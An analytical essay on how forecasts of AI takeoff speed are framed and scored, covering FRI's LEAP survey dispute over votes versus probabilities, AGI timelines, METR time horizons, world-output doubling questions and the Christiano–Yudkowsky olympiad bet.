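An ability counts if some AI system has it, even if nobody sells or uses that system. The system must be roughly as reliable as professionals in 2025, and its computing must cost no more than their pay for the same amount of time.

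Murphy and colleagues' summary says that AI in the rapid scenario compresses years of research into "days and weeks", but the version given to forecasters said "days, weeks, or months". Doing three years of work in three months is a 12-fold speed-up, while doing it in three days is a 365-fold one. Someone who reads only the summary will picture a more extreme scenario than the forecasters did.

The question also measures the level AI has reached by a fixed date, not how fast it moves between milestones. If AI improves steadily and reaches the rapid scenario in November 2030, the panel should choose "rapid". If AI is still at the slow level that December, the panel should choose "slow", even if an extremely fast takeoff produces superintelligence within the next six months. Superintelligence in 2028 would also count only as "rapid", because there is no higher option. The answers therefore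 can't show how likely forecasters think an intelligence explosion is.

### A world that matches half of the rapid scenario

Suppose that by December 2030 AI can do years of research in weeks, outperform every freelance programmer and write prize-winning novels, but no car can drive itself everywhere and household robots still need help with the dishwasher. This outcome would match the rapid scenario in three rows of the table and the slow scenario in two.

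FRI tells respondents to choose the scenario that fits best "in sum", without saying how much each ability counts. One panelist might choose "rapid" because three of the five rows match it. Another might score slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3, get an average of 2.2, and choose "moderate", although none of the rows match that scenario. Someone who thinks a world with clumsy robots can't be the rapid scenario might choose "slow". For readers interested in takeoff, "rapid" is the best fit whatever the robots can do, because the research row matters most to them and faster research would drive an intelligence explosion.

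A mixed result of this kind is quite likely. Murphy and colleagues report that robotics was the limitation forecasters agreed on most, and one expected rapid progress in most fields but closer to moderate progress in robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which panelists estimated many risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. If those scenarios combine as many abilities as the 2025 ones, it may also be unclear which set of estimates applies to what actually happens.

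### What a forecast of 23% means

On average, the experts forecast that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The average forecast for "rapid" was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts, which could be partly because people with no firm opinion gave each scenario about a third.

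The 23% is a forecast of a vote, not the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could give that figure while being almost certain how fast AI will progress. Forecasting a vote is how intersubjective resolution works, but Murphy and colleagues class the question under "ground truth" because the vote itself will be a fact.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI in 2030 will look like the mixed world above, which she would call moderate. She expects 25% of the panel to call it "rapid", 50% "moderate" and 25% "slow". She gives the other 10% to a world with less progress, where she expects the split to be 5%, 40% and 55%. Her best forecast for "rapid" is the weighted average, 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%. The same calculation gives 49% for "moderate" and 28% for "slow". These forecasts match the experts' average answers, even though she gives no chance to what she would call rapid progress.

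Other beliefs lead to the same forecast. A second forecaster gives a 23% chance to progress so dramatic that every panelist would choose "rapid", and expects none to choose it otherwise. A third gives rapid progress a 40% chance but thinks panelists are hard to impress. He expects only 55% of them to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 2% if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Chance that progress is rapid | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | Forecast share choosing "rapid" |
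| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects a mixed world | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Expects a unanimous panel | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Expects a sceptical panel | 40% | 40% | 23% |

If rapid progress has probability *p*, and a share *a* of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and a share *b* would if it didn't, the forecast should be *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This equals *p* whatever the value of *p* only if the whole panel would choose "rapid" when rapid progress had happened and nobody would when it hadn't.

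Forecasters also need to know who will vote. According to the question, 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but Murphy and colleagues' final count was 22% and 24%. If 40% of computer scientists, 10% of economists and 25% of everyone else would choose "rapid", the panel's total would be about 30% with the stated mix and 25% with the actual one. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the professions gave similar forecasts on most questions. Panelists' votes will also affect their own scores, though one vote among 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points.

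### The dispute over the published result

When FRI released the paper in November 2025, it presented the 23% as a probability. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario, and used the figure to argue that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

The dispute began that week on the Effective Altruism Forum with Yarrow Bouchard's post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Respondents who expect AI to stall have to choose it anyway, and calling such an ambitious scenario "slow" might lead respondents to raise their expectations. Bouchard later pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect reliable household robots until mid-2032, whereas the slow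 scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030.

One of the paper's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario as well as worlds with more than the rapid one, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the complaint that some forecasters had no valid option, but not the worry about raised expectations. FRI could test for that effect by giving a random half of respondents a slow scenario in which AI hardly improves. The author said that LEAP was already testing framing and that results would follow.

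About a week later, Bouchard used an election analogy to raise the difference between votes and probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance might be 70% or 90%.

Bouchard's second analogy is less convincing. He imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard thought that a forecaster who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%. But FRI penalises the square of the error on estimates like this. Answering 100% gives an expected penalty of 4,900 (0.49 × 100²), while answering 51% gives about 2,500. The forecaster should therefore answer 51%, the same as her probability of an eruption. The best answer matches her probability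 because the experts will nearly all agree about the volcano, whereas they probably won't agree about a mixed world in 2030.

The author at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's collective judgment is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. By 2 December, FRI had changed the text. The paper now says the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

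A few days later, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that the original paper had mixed up three questions. The survey asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". A footnote described this as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text described it as the probability that rapid progress would happen. In titotal's example, someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should forecast a share of about 35% if FRI penalises the square of the error, because she expects some panelists to choose "rapid" even if progress is slower. If FRI penalises the size of the error instead, her best forecast is about 20%. Respondents would have had to know the scoring rule and do this calculation to answer correctly.

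Few of them are likely to have done so. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey, or about seven minutes per question. One superforecaster said on the forum that he had answered the wrong question. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because many respondents misinterpreted it. The correction makes the paper match the survey's wording, but nobody can tell how many respondents forecast the vote and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

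FRI's main defence, as titotal reports it, was that it wants to measure how accurate experts are. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but the result of a vote will be clear. Ezra Karger of FRI added that even if a stubborn panelist named Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, his forecast of what his peers will say is still useful. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't help readers who want to know what the experts themselves expect. If Bob forecasts a 50% share for "rapid", he may think rapid progress has an even chance, or that his peers vote at random.

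Karger also said that this error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, because each had several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the rest of the paper could still be sound, but noted that few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers often pick out single figures.

Titotal suggests asking separately for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each scenario gets the most votes, and the share of the panel that would agree with the respondent if progress really were rapid. The first question would have distinguished all three forecasters in the table above. FRI couldn't score answers to that question, but it could score answers to the second and use them to measure accuracy.

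### AGI by 2050, on one condition

In April and May 2026, FRI asked LEAP panelists a two-part question about AGI. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this to happen, assuming it does.

In its main text, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires an AGI system to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A footnote instead describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That is a higher standard, because the best professionals perform well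 above the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

FRI's heading says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". This makes AGI by 2050 sound like an even bet, but the 50% applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives the overall probabilities:

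| By | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that is in about 2057. The condition therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier. (This combines medians from two parts of the question, so it is only approximate.)

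The remaining 20% covers worlds where AGI never arrives, arrives after 2100, or arrives but most of the panel won't accept that it has. The wording suggests that the date is when voters accept that AGI exists, as in Manifold's monthly polls on AGI. That could be years after AGI appears. FRI would also have to keep a panel going for decades to settle the question.

These answers give another reason not to treat the 23% as a probability. In the rapid scenario, AI competes with the best people at mental work and also repairs plumbing, so the scenario is in most respects harder to reach than AGI. If experts saw a 23% chance of it by 2030, they should see at least a similar chance of AGI by then and a higher one by 2039, but the table above gives only 20% for 2039. Using the median forecast for "rapid", which was also 20%, still gives the same probability to a harder milestone nine years earlier.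 The comparison isn't exact, because FRI asked the questions almost a year apart and a world can match the rapid scenario better than the other scenarios without matching all of it.

### A question with an outside measure

In the same survey, FRI asked what the highest *80% time horizon* published on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, would be by the end of 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

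On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had expected a rise of 1.9 hours by December, and 1.6 hours of that rise came in less than three weeks. The public's median forecast was already too low. Anyone could check this without a vote, but forecasters who answered the scenario question must wait until December 2030 for their result.

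The record changes only when METR tests a new model and publishes the result, so the jump doesn't mean that AI improved that much in three weeks. The forecasts are also harder to judge because someone who answered on 10 May may have known about Mythos, while someone who answered on 21 April couldn't have.

An outside measure also lets readers check forecasts against each other. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, a pace that would take the time horizon past 8 hours in September 2027. But when FRI asked for the year it would reach 8 hours, the median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers.

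A time horizon covers less than the rapid scenario does, because a model could complete 8-hour programming tasks reliably and still be unable to choose a good research problem or work with a customer. FRI got a quick and clear result by asking the narrower question.

### The pilot on accelerated AI research

FRI also worked with METR on a small pilot survey about whether AI could speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports the answers of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. All of the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took its figures for superforecasters from this pilot.

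The question was whether "effective compute" would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

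If effective compute doubled every year from 2018 to 2024, it rose 64-fold in six years. The question would then require the same rise in two years, or a doubling every four months. This is what METR means by a threefold acceleration.

The last two-year period that ends before 2029 starts around the beginning of 2027. If progress continued at its old pace throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast throughout 2028 to fit six years' worth into two (1 + 5 = 6). An acceleration to three times the old pace that began in January 2028 would therefore miss the deadline, however long it lasted.

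Effective compute is also much harder to observe than a time horizon. Comparing two models requires estimating how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. For models several years apart, that may be more than anyone has. The question deals with this by having a hypothetical expert panel judge the models' relative economic value, so it also relies on judgment.

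The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. FRI and METR also asked for the probability under several conditions. If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concludes that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups, but almost all the change came from the superforecasters.

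The experts' tiny change is strange, because AI that can do month-long research projects should make faster progress more likely. Perhaps they were already almost sure that such AI would arrive. If an expert gives acceleration a 20.5% chance with such AI and 10% without it, her overall figure is 20% only if she thinks such AI is about 95% likely. The tiny change could also be an accident of the small sample, since the median of eight answers is the average of the middle two.

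When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This assumption had a much larger effect than the similar-sounding one about AI completing a month-long project, which the experts evidently considered far short of replacing a researcher. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

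The participants also disagreed about what a threefold acceleration would involve. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within one year. The median expert gave each event a probability of over 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained. In their written explanations, the experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about this. The definition of effective compute specified how fast AI would be improving but not what it would be able to do.

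## Output doublings and the mathematics olympiad bet as indirect tests

World output is easier to measure than effective compute, because statisticians already estimate it every year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, used world output to turn the dispute over takeoff speed into a question about economic growth. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If output grows 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. To double in four years, it must grow by an average of 19% a year, and to double in one year, it must grow by 100%.

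Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to produce 100% growth, people will have weaker AI that can produce perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects a much more abrupt takeoff. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) puts this definition to forecasters by asking whether a "complete" four-year doubling of output will come before the first one-year doubling. Forecasting closes in 2030, twenty years before the scheduled resolution date. In October 2025, the forecast was 57%, from 222 people. A related question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), had a forecast of 61% in September 2025, from 45 people.

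Neither title mentions AI, so nobody has to decide when AI reached human level. But the main question's title also leaves out which data source to use, how to treat overlapping intervals, and how the question resolves if neither doubling happens, any of which can change the answer.

### Three invented economies

These figures show output at an annual rate, starting from 100:

| | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C |
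| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2036 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End of 2037 | 115 | 104 | 106 |
| End of 2038 | 140 | 108 | 114 |
| End of 2039 | 180 | 113 | 126 |
| Mid-2040 | 205 | 116 | 140 |
| End of 2040 | 235 | 120 | 205 |
| Mid-2041 | 320 | 160 | 290 |
| End of 2041 | 480 | 250 | 400 |

The question resolves Yes for Economy A because its output has more than doubled by mid-2040, before the first one-year doubling (from 235 to 480) begins at the end of that year.

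The question should resolve No for Economy B, which grows at an ordinary pace until the end of 2040 and then doubles within a year. But its output at the end of 2041 is more than twice its output at the end of 2037, so it has also completed a four-year doubling. If growth is smooth between the dates shown, the four-year doubling finishes about two months before the one-year doubling, because it starts from a lower level of output and reaches twice that level sooner. If finishing first were enough, the question would resolve Yes for every steadily growing economy. AI Impacts avoids this by requiring the slower doubling to be complete before the faster one begins.

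The answer for Economy C depends on the data source. Its four-year doubling finishes at the end of 2040, but a one-year doubling (from 140 in mid-2040 to 290 in mid-2041) has already begun by then, so on the strict reading the answer is No. A judge with only the year-end figures would see growth of 63% in 2040 and 95% in 2041, find a four-year doubling but no one-year doubling, and answer Yes.

### If neither doubling happens

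WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked Metaculus users for the chance that world output would double within a four-year period before 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters put it at 43%. Christiano's question can resolve Yes only if there is a four-year doubling. If that doubling must also happen by 2050, the 57% forecast for his question is inconsistent with the 43% forecast, because it should be no higher.

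The forecasts do fit together if people expect Metaculus to annul the question when neither doubling happens. The 57% is then the chance of Yes given at least one doubling. Since a one-year doubling normally produces a four-year doubling too, as in economy B, the chance of at least one is about 43%. The overall chances by 2050 are then:

- Four-year doubling first: 0.57 × 43%, or about 25%
- One-year doubling without an earlier four-year one: 0.43 × 43%, or about 18%
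- Neither: 57%

On this reading, someone who takes the published 57% as the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 overstates that chance by more than a factor of two. The mismatch could also arise because some forecasters are thinking about what happens after 2050, or because different people answered the two questions.

Yudkowsky's scenario would also count as "neither". If AI killed everyone while growth was still 5%, takeoff would have been extremely fast, but the question would never resolve No, so a forecaster who expects this cannot express it here.

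### Recoveries, revisions and missing growth

Suppose a pandemic cuts world output from 100 to 45, and over the next four years it recovers to 92. Output has doubled in four years, so the question would resolve Yes on its plain wording, although the world is poorer than before the pandemic and AI played no part. Other Metaculus questions avoid this problem. One asks when output will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so a recovery to the old peak doesn't count. Another, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), asks about growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. That ties growth to AI but brings back the problem of deciding when human-level AI arrived.

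People could also make the opposite mistake. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raises the possibility that, after a pandemic or another crisis, people would spend years mistaking growth caused by AI for ordinary catch-up growth.

Statisticians also revise their estimates. If the first figures show output rising from 100 to 201 in four years and a revision lowers the 201 to 197, the doubling disappears. Kalshi's policy in its Oscars market was to keep the first published figure, but a question with decades to run could wait for revisions. The result also depends on how countries' outputs are added together, because a boom concentrated in rich countries raises world output more at market exchange rates than at rates adjusted for local prices.

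AI could also improve enormously without much effect on output. If it makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of its old price, so people can buy 1.8 times as much. If it makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, they can still buy only 2.0 times as much, because the other half costs the same as before.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a related problem. AI's share of the economy could grow steadily for years but be too small to affect total output until shortly before AI takes over most work. Growth figures would then show a sudden jump despite the gradual progress.

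A reply there, evidently by Christiano, works out when this would happen if AI could simply replace human labour. Let human output stay at 1 while AI output multiplies by a fixed factor each year:

| Yearly growth of AI output | Total output when the first one-year doubling starts | Total four years earlier | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 3.00 | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
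| 5-fold | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

With threefold growth, the ratio is just below 2, and ordinary growth in human output would push it above 2. The takeoff therefore counts as slow if AI output grows threefold a year or less, and as fast if it grows much faster. Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year, but expected other factors to slow the takeoff. For instance, people and AI may produce more together than they would separately.

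He had given a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and in the reply he raised it to 40–50%. But he placed nearly all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought some reasonable measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they valued AI research. If so, the choice of data source could decide the question, and two forecasters who expect the same future could give opposite answers.

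### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky had a long written exchange about takeoff, in which they looked for near-term events that they would predict differently. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed target for AI, required a system to win a gold medal. When someone mentioned that the Metaculus forecast for this happening by 2025 was about 8%, Yudkowsky said "at least 16%".

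The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and applied his 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

Christiano first gave a 4% probability to an AI winning a gold medal. He then looked through ten past contests and found that gold was easier than he remembered, because in some years four solved problems are enough. He thought a very good theorem-proving program could plausibly win gold in two of the ten years, and that four more looked tough but possible. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and gave 4% to the separate event of an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for an AI solving the hardest problem.

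Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. A silver or bronze medal would count for neither side. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", and Christiano later took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

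Christiano used a fixed rule to identify the hardest problem. He chose problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he chose problem 3. Commenters objected that the hardest problem for people can be easy for a machine. One pointed out that a program could prove the third problem of 2005 in a single line. Christiano conceded that there might be a 10% chance of a problem like that being the hardest in one of the four years, and a 50% chance of an AI solving it if it did appear. Together these give a 5% chance, which is more than the 4% he had given for an AI solving the hardest problem by any means.

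Shortly before the 2025 contest, he added detailed rules in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to earn gold counting only fully correct answers, and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred separate systems and report the best one.

Traders had argued about whether a new model could win the bet by solving an old contest it hadn't seen, since Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano tried to settle this by saying he would judge only by the 2025 contest. If developers had been free to attempt its problems until December, he would have given 10% instead of 8%. Manifold had already closed a cash version of the market as N/A because it considered the criteria inadequate.

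### Gold without the hardest problem

On 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, the Manifold price was 45%. A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems, and Google DeepMind soon announced the same result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI hadn't taken part officially, and three former medallists graded its answers. According to an OpenAI researcher's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the students and used no tools or internet.

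Neither model solved problem 6. It was a combinatorics problem and problem 3 was number theory, so problem 6 was also the hardest under Christiano's rule.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yes |
| The technical capability exists by the end of 2025 | 10%, on his later reading | 16% | Yes |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | Not given | No |
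| An open-source AI meets the Grand Challenge | Not part of the bet | Not part of the bet | No |

A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market resolved Yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the outcome was not clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. He was right about that problem, but Yudkowsky won because the bet was on gold.

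The rule for choosing the hardest problem had already mattered in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, though Manifold traders noted that it took days. The system failed to solve problem 3, which counted as the hardest under the rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Yudkowsky's win was also very narrow. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, so he would have lost the bet if the threshold had been 36.

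The problems were also unusual in that only one was hard, while a normal year has two. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which ranged from 5 to 50 that year. AI solved the five problems rated 25 or below, but not problem 6, which was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. In a normal year, models of the same ability might well have missed gold.

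### What the gold medal was worth as evidence

Neither man predicted the gold medal. Yudkowsky thought there was an 84% chance that no AI would win one by 2025, and Christiano thought 92%. The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Likelihood ratio | Someone who trusted both equally now gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
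| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2.0 for Yudkowsky | 67% to Yudkowsky's view |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 for Christiano | 52% to Christiano's view |

The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and about 1/8. Christiano recorded these as the stakes, with Yudkowsky gaining one bit of credit if an AI won gold and Christiano gaining an eighth of a bit if none did. It would take five independent one-bit wins to move someone from 50% to over 95% confidence.

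One commenter thought even a factor of two was far too much and suggested 1.05. Both men had spent only a few hours on the question, so the bet partly tested how well they had guessed the difficulty of olympiad problems. Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

The factor of two also compares two people's forecasts of a medal, and the better forecaster of medals could still be wrong about takeoff. The evidence gold provides about takeoff depends on how much more likely gold was if takeoff would be fast than if it would be slow. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a win for AI might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%. His odds would go from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he thought gold was 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold overall, this gives about a 13% chance of gold if takeoff would be hard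 and 6% if it wouldn't.

His reason was that an early gold medal would suggest that progress depends on how hard engineers try and what people choose to work on, instead of following smoothly from larger models. A field could then advance suddenly once people worked on it seriously. But he said in advance that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule he should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

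The path to gold doesn't look much like a leap either. Google's system scored 28 points in 2024, with more time, and 35 a year later. The median Metaculus date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028 and 2026. Most of the shift in the forecast came in the first year, long before any AI won a medal. Forecasters had badly underestimated the speed of progress, but that doesn't show that the progress was sudden.

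Epoch AI argues that the medal revealed little. A Google model had already solved a US national olympiad problem in May 2025 with a difficulty rating of 30, higher than any of the five problems that AI solved at the IMO. The new achievement was reliability, since the models had one submission for each problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published before the contest, similarly separates results that would generate hype from results that would show something new.

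In a comment on Manifold just before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He blamed part of his error on a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine, and part on Yudkowsky having picked the prediction he disagreed with most.

In 2022, Christiano had also listed the bet's limits as a test. It would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people were then working on theorem proving. It would also provide little evidence about investment in economically important areas, since theorem proving wasn't one. And there was hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate. By 2025 the field had become more crowded, with several companies competing for the medal. If anything, that makes the result weaker evidence against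 Christiano, who expects smooth progress where many people are trying.

The bet also concerned a milestone well before the period that takeoff questions cover. Students win gold medals every year, and a system that matches them on six problems may be unable to run a laboratory or do most jobs. Someone certain of gold in 2025 could still have expected thirty years between human-level AI and superintelligence, and someone who thought gold impossible before 2040 could have expected a month or less, so the result would have given neither of them evidence about the length of that interval.

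Yudkowsky stressed that they had settled on the olympiad only after he named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own. One was the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on something similar and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. For the growth to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that automation was the cause, which rules out a recovery from a pandemic. This bet would have been much closer to their real disagreement, but Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

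## Which of these forecasts can be compared

Two forecasts are directly comparable only if they cover the same stretch of AI progress under the same conditions. The table lists the main questions. "None" in the second column means the question has no starting milestone and is only about whether or when something will happen.

| Question | Starting milestone | End milestone | Form of answer | Condition | Judge | Respondents and date | Headline answer |
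| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Probability within 2 and 30 years | HLMI exists | Nobody | 170 responses, 2012–13 | 10%, 75% |
| AI Impacts, speed-up | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Technology improves dramatically faster, e.g. tenfold | Probability within 2 and 30 years | HLMI exists | Nobody | 298 AI researchers, 2023 | 20%, 80% |
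| AI Impacts, superintelligence | HLMI, as above | Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper at all professions | Probability within 2 and 30 years | HLMI exists | Nobody | 282 AI researchers, 2023 | 10%, 60% |
| AI Impacts, feedback | AI does nearly all research and development | Progress over ten times faster in under 5 years | One of five bands | None | Nobody | 299 AI researchers, 2023 | 41–60% |
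| Metaculus, weak to strong AGI | Four tests | Four other tests, including a model car | Two separate dates | None | Metaculus | About 1,800 and 1,900, October 2026 | 38 months between medians |
| Metaculus, superintelligence (casens) | Weak AGI | "Superintelligent AI" | Distribution over months | Weak AGI exists | Metaculus | 332, October 2025 | 32.8 months |
| Metaculus, oracle (Barnett) | Weak AGI | "Superintelligent oracle" | Distribution over months | Weak AGI exists | Metaculus | 240, October 2025 | 22.4 months |
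| Metaculus, OpenAI's Critical level | None | OpenAI reports the level | Date | None | OpenAI, through its report | 45, November 2025 | September 2031 |
| Manifold, explosion before 2035 | None | Rapid self-improvement far beyond human ability | Yes or no | None | Market's creator | 15 traders, October 2025 | 78% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | None | Panelists choose "rapid" in 2030 | Share of votes | None | The panel | 339 experts, 2025 | 23% of votes |
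| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | None | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Probability, then a year | For the year: agreement before 2100 | The panel | Experts, April–May 2026 | 80%, 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute and METR | None | Six years' progress in two, before 2029 | Probability | None | Hypothetical panel | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, 2025 | 20%, 8% |
| Metaculus, world output | None | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Yes or no | Perhaps that a doubling happens | Metaculus | 222, October 2025 | 57% |
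| Olympiad bet | None | AI wins gold by 2025 | Probability | None | Christiano and Yudkowsky | The same two, 2021–22 | 8%, 16% |

Seven of the fourteen questions have no starting milestone, so their answers alone can't be used to work out the length of a takeoff. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question over time, such as AI Impacts' medians from 2016 to 2023, though the respondents still change. The closest match between two different questions is AI Impacts' question on superintelligence and casens's question on Metaculus.

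### 10% against 44%

The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI. Casens's question doesn't give a two-year probability, but it can be estimated from the quartiles. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a quarter of the probability below 9.46 months and half below 32.8. Spreading the second quarter evenly on a logarithmic scale, where 10 to 20 months counts as much as 20 to 40, gives 25% + 25% × ln(24/9.46)/ln(32.8/9.46), or 44%. An ordinary scale gives a similar result, 41%.

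Weak AGI is much easier to reach than HLMI, so the period measured by the Metaculus question starts earlier and has to cover more progress. That alone should put the Metaculus figure below 10%. The figure is instead over four times that, or seven times in terms of odds, so other differences must outweigh the effect of the earlier start.

The end milestone probably matters most in deciding which forecasts can be compared. One Metaculus definition of superintelligent AI requires a system that can match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, or can learn to within seven days. Casens's question very probably uses this definition. Casens opened the question in 2021, and the definition's examples include Nobel-winning science and professional football, which fit two of the question's tags ("Nobel Prize" and "RoboCup").

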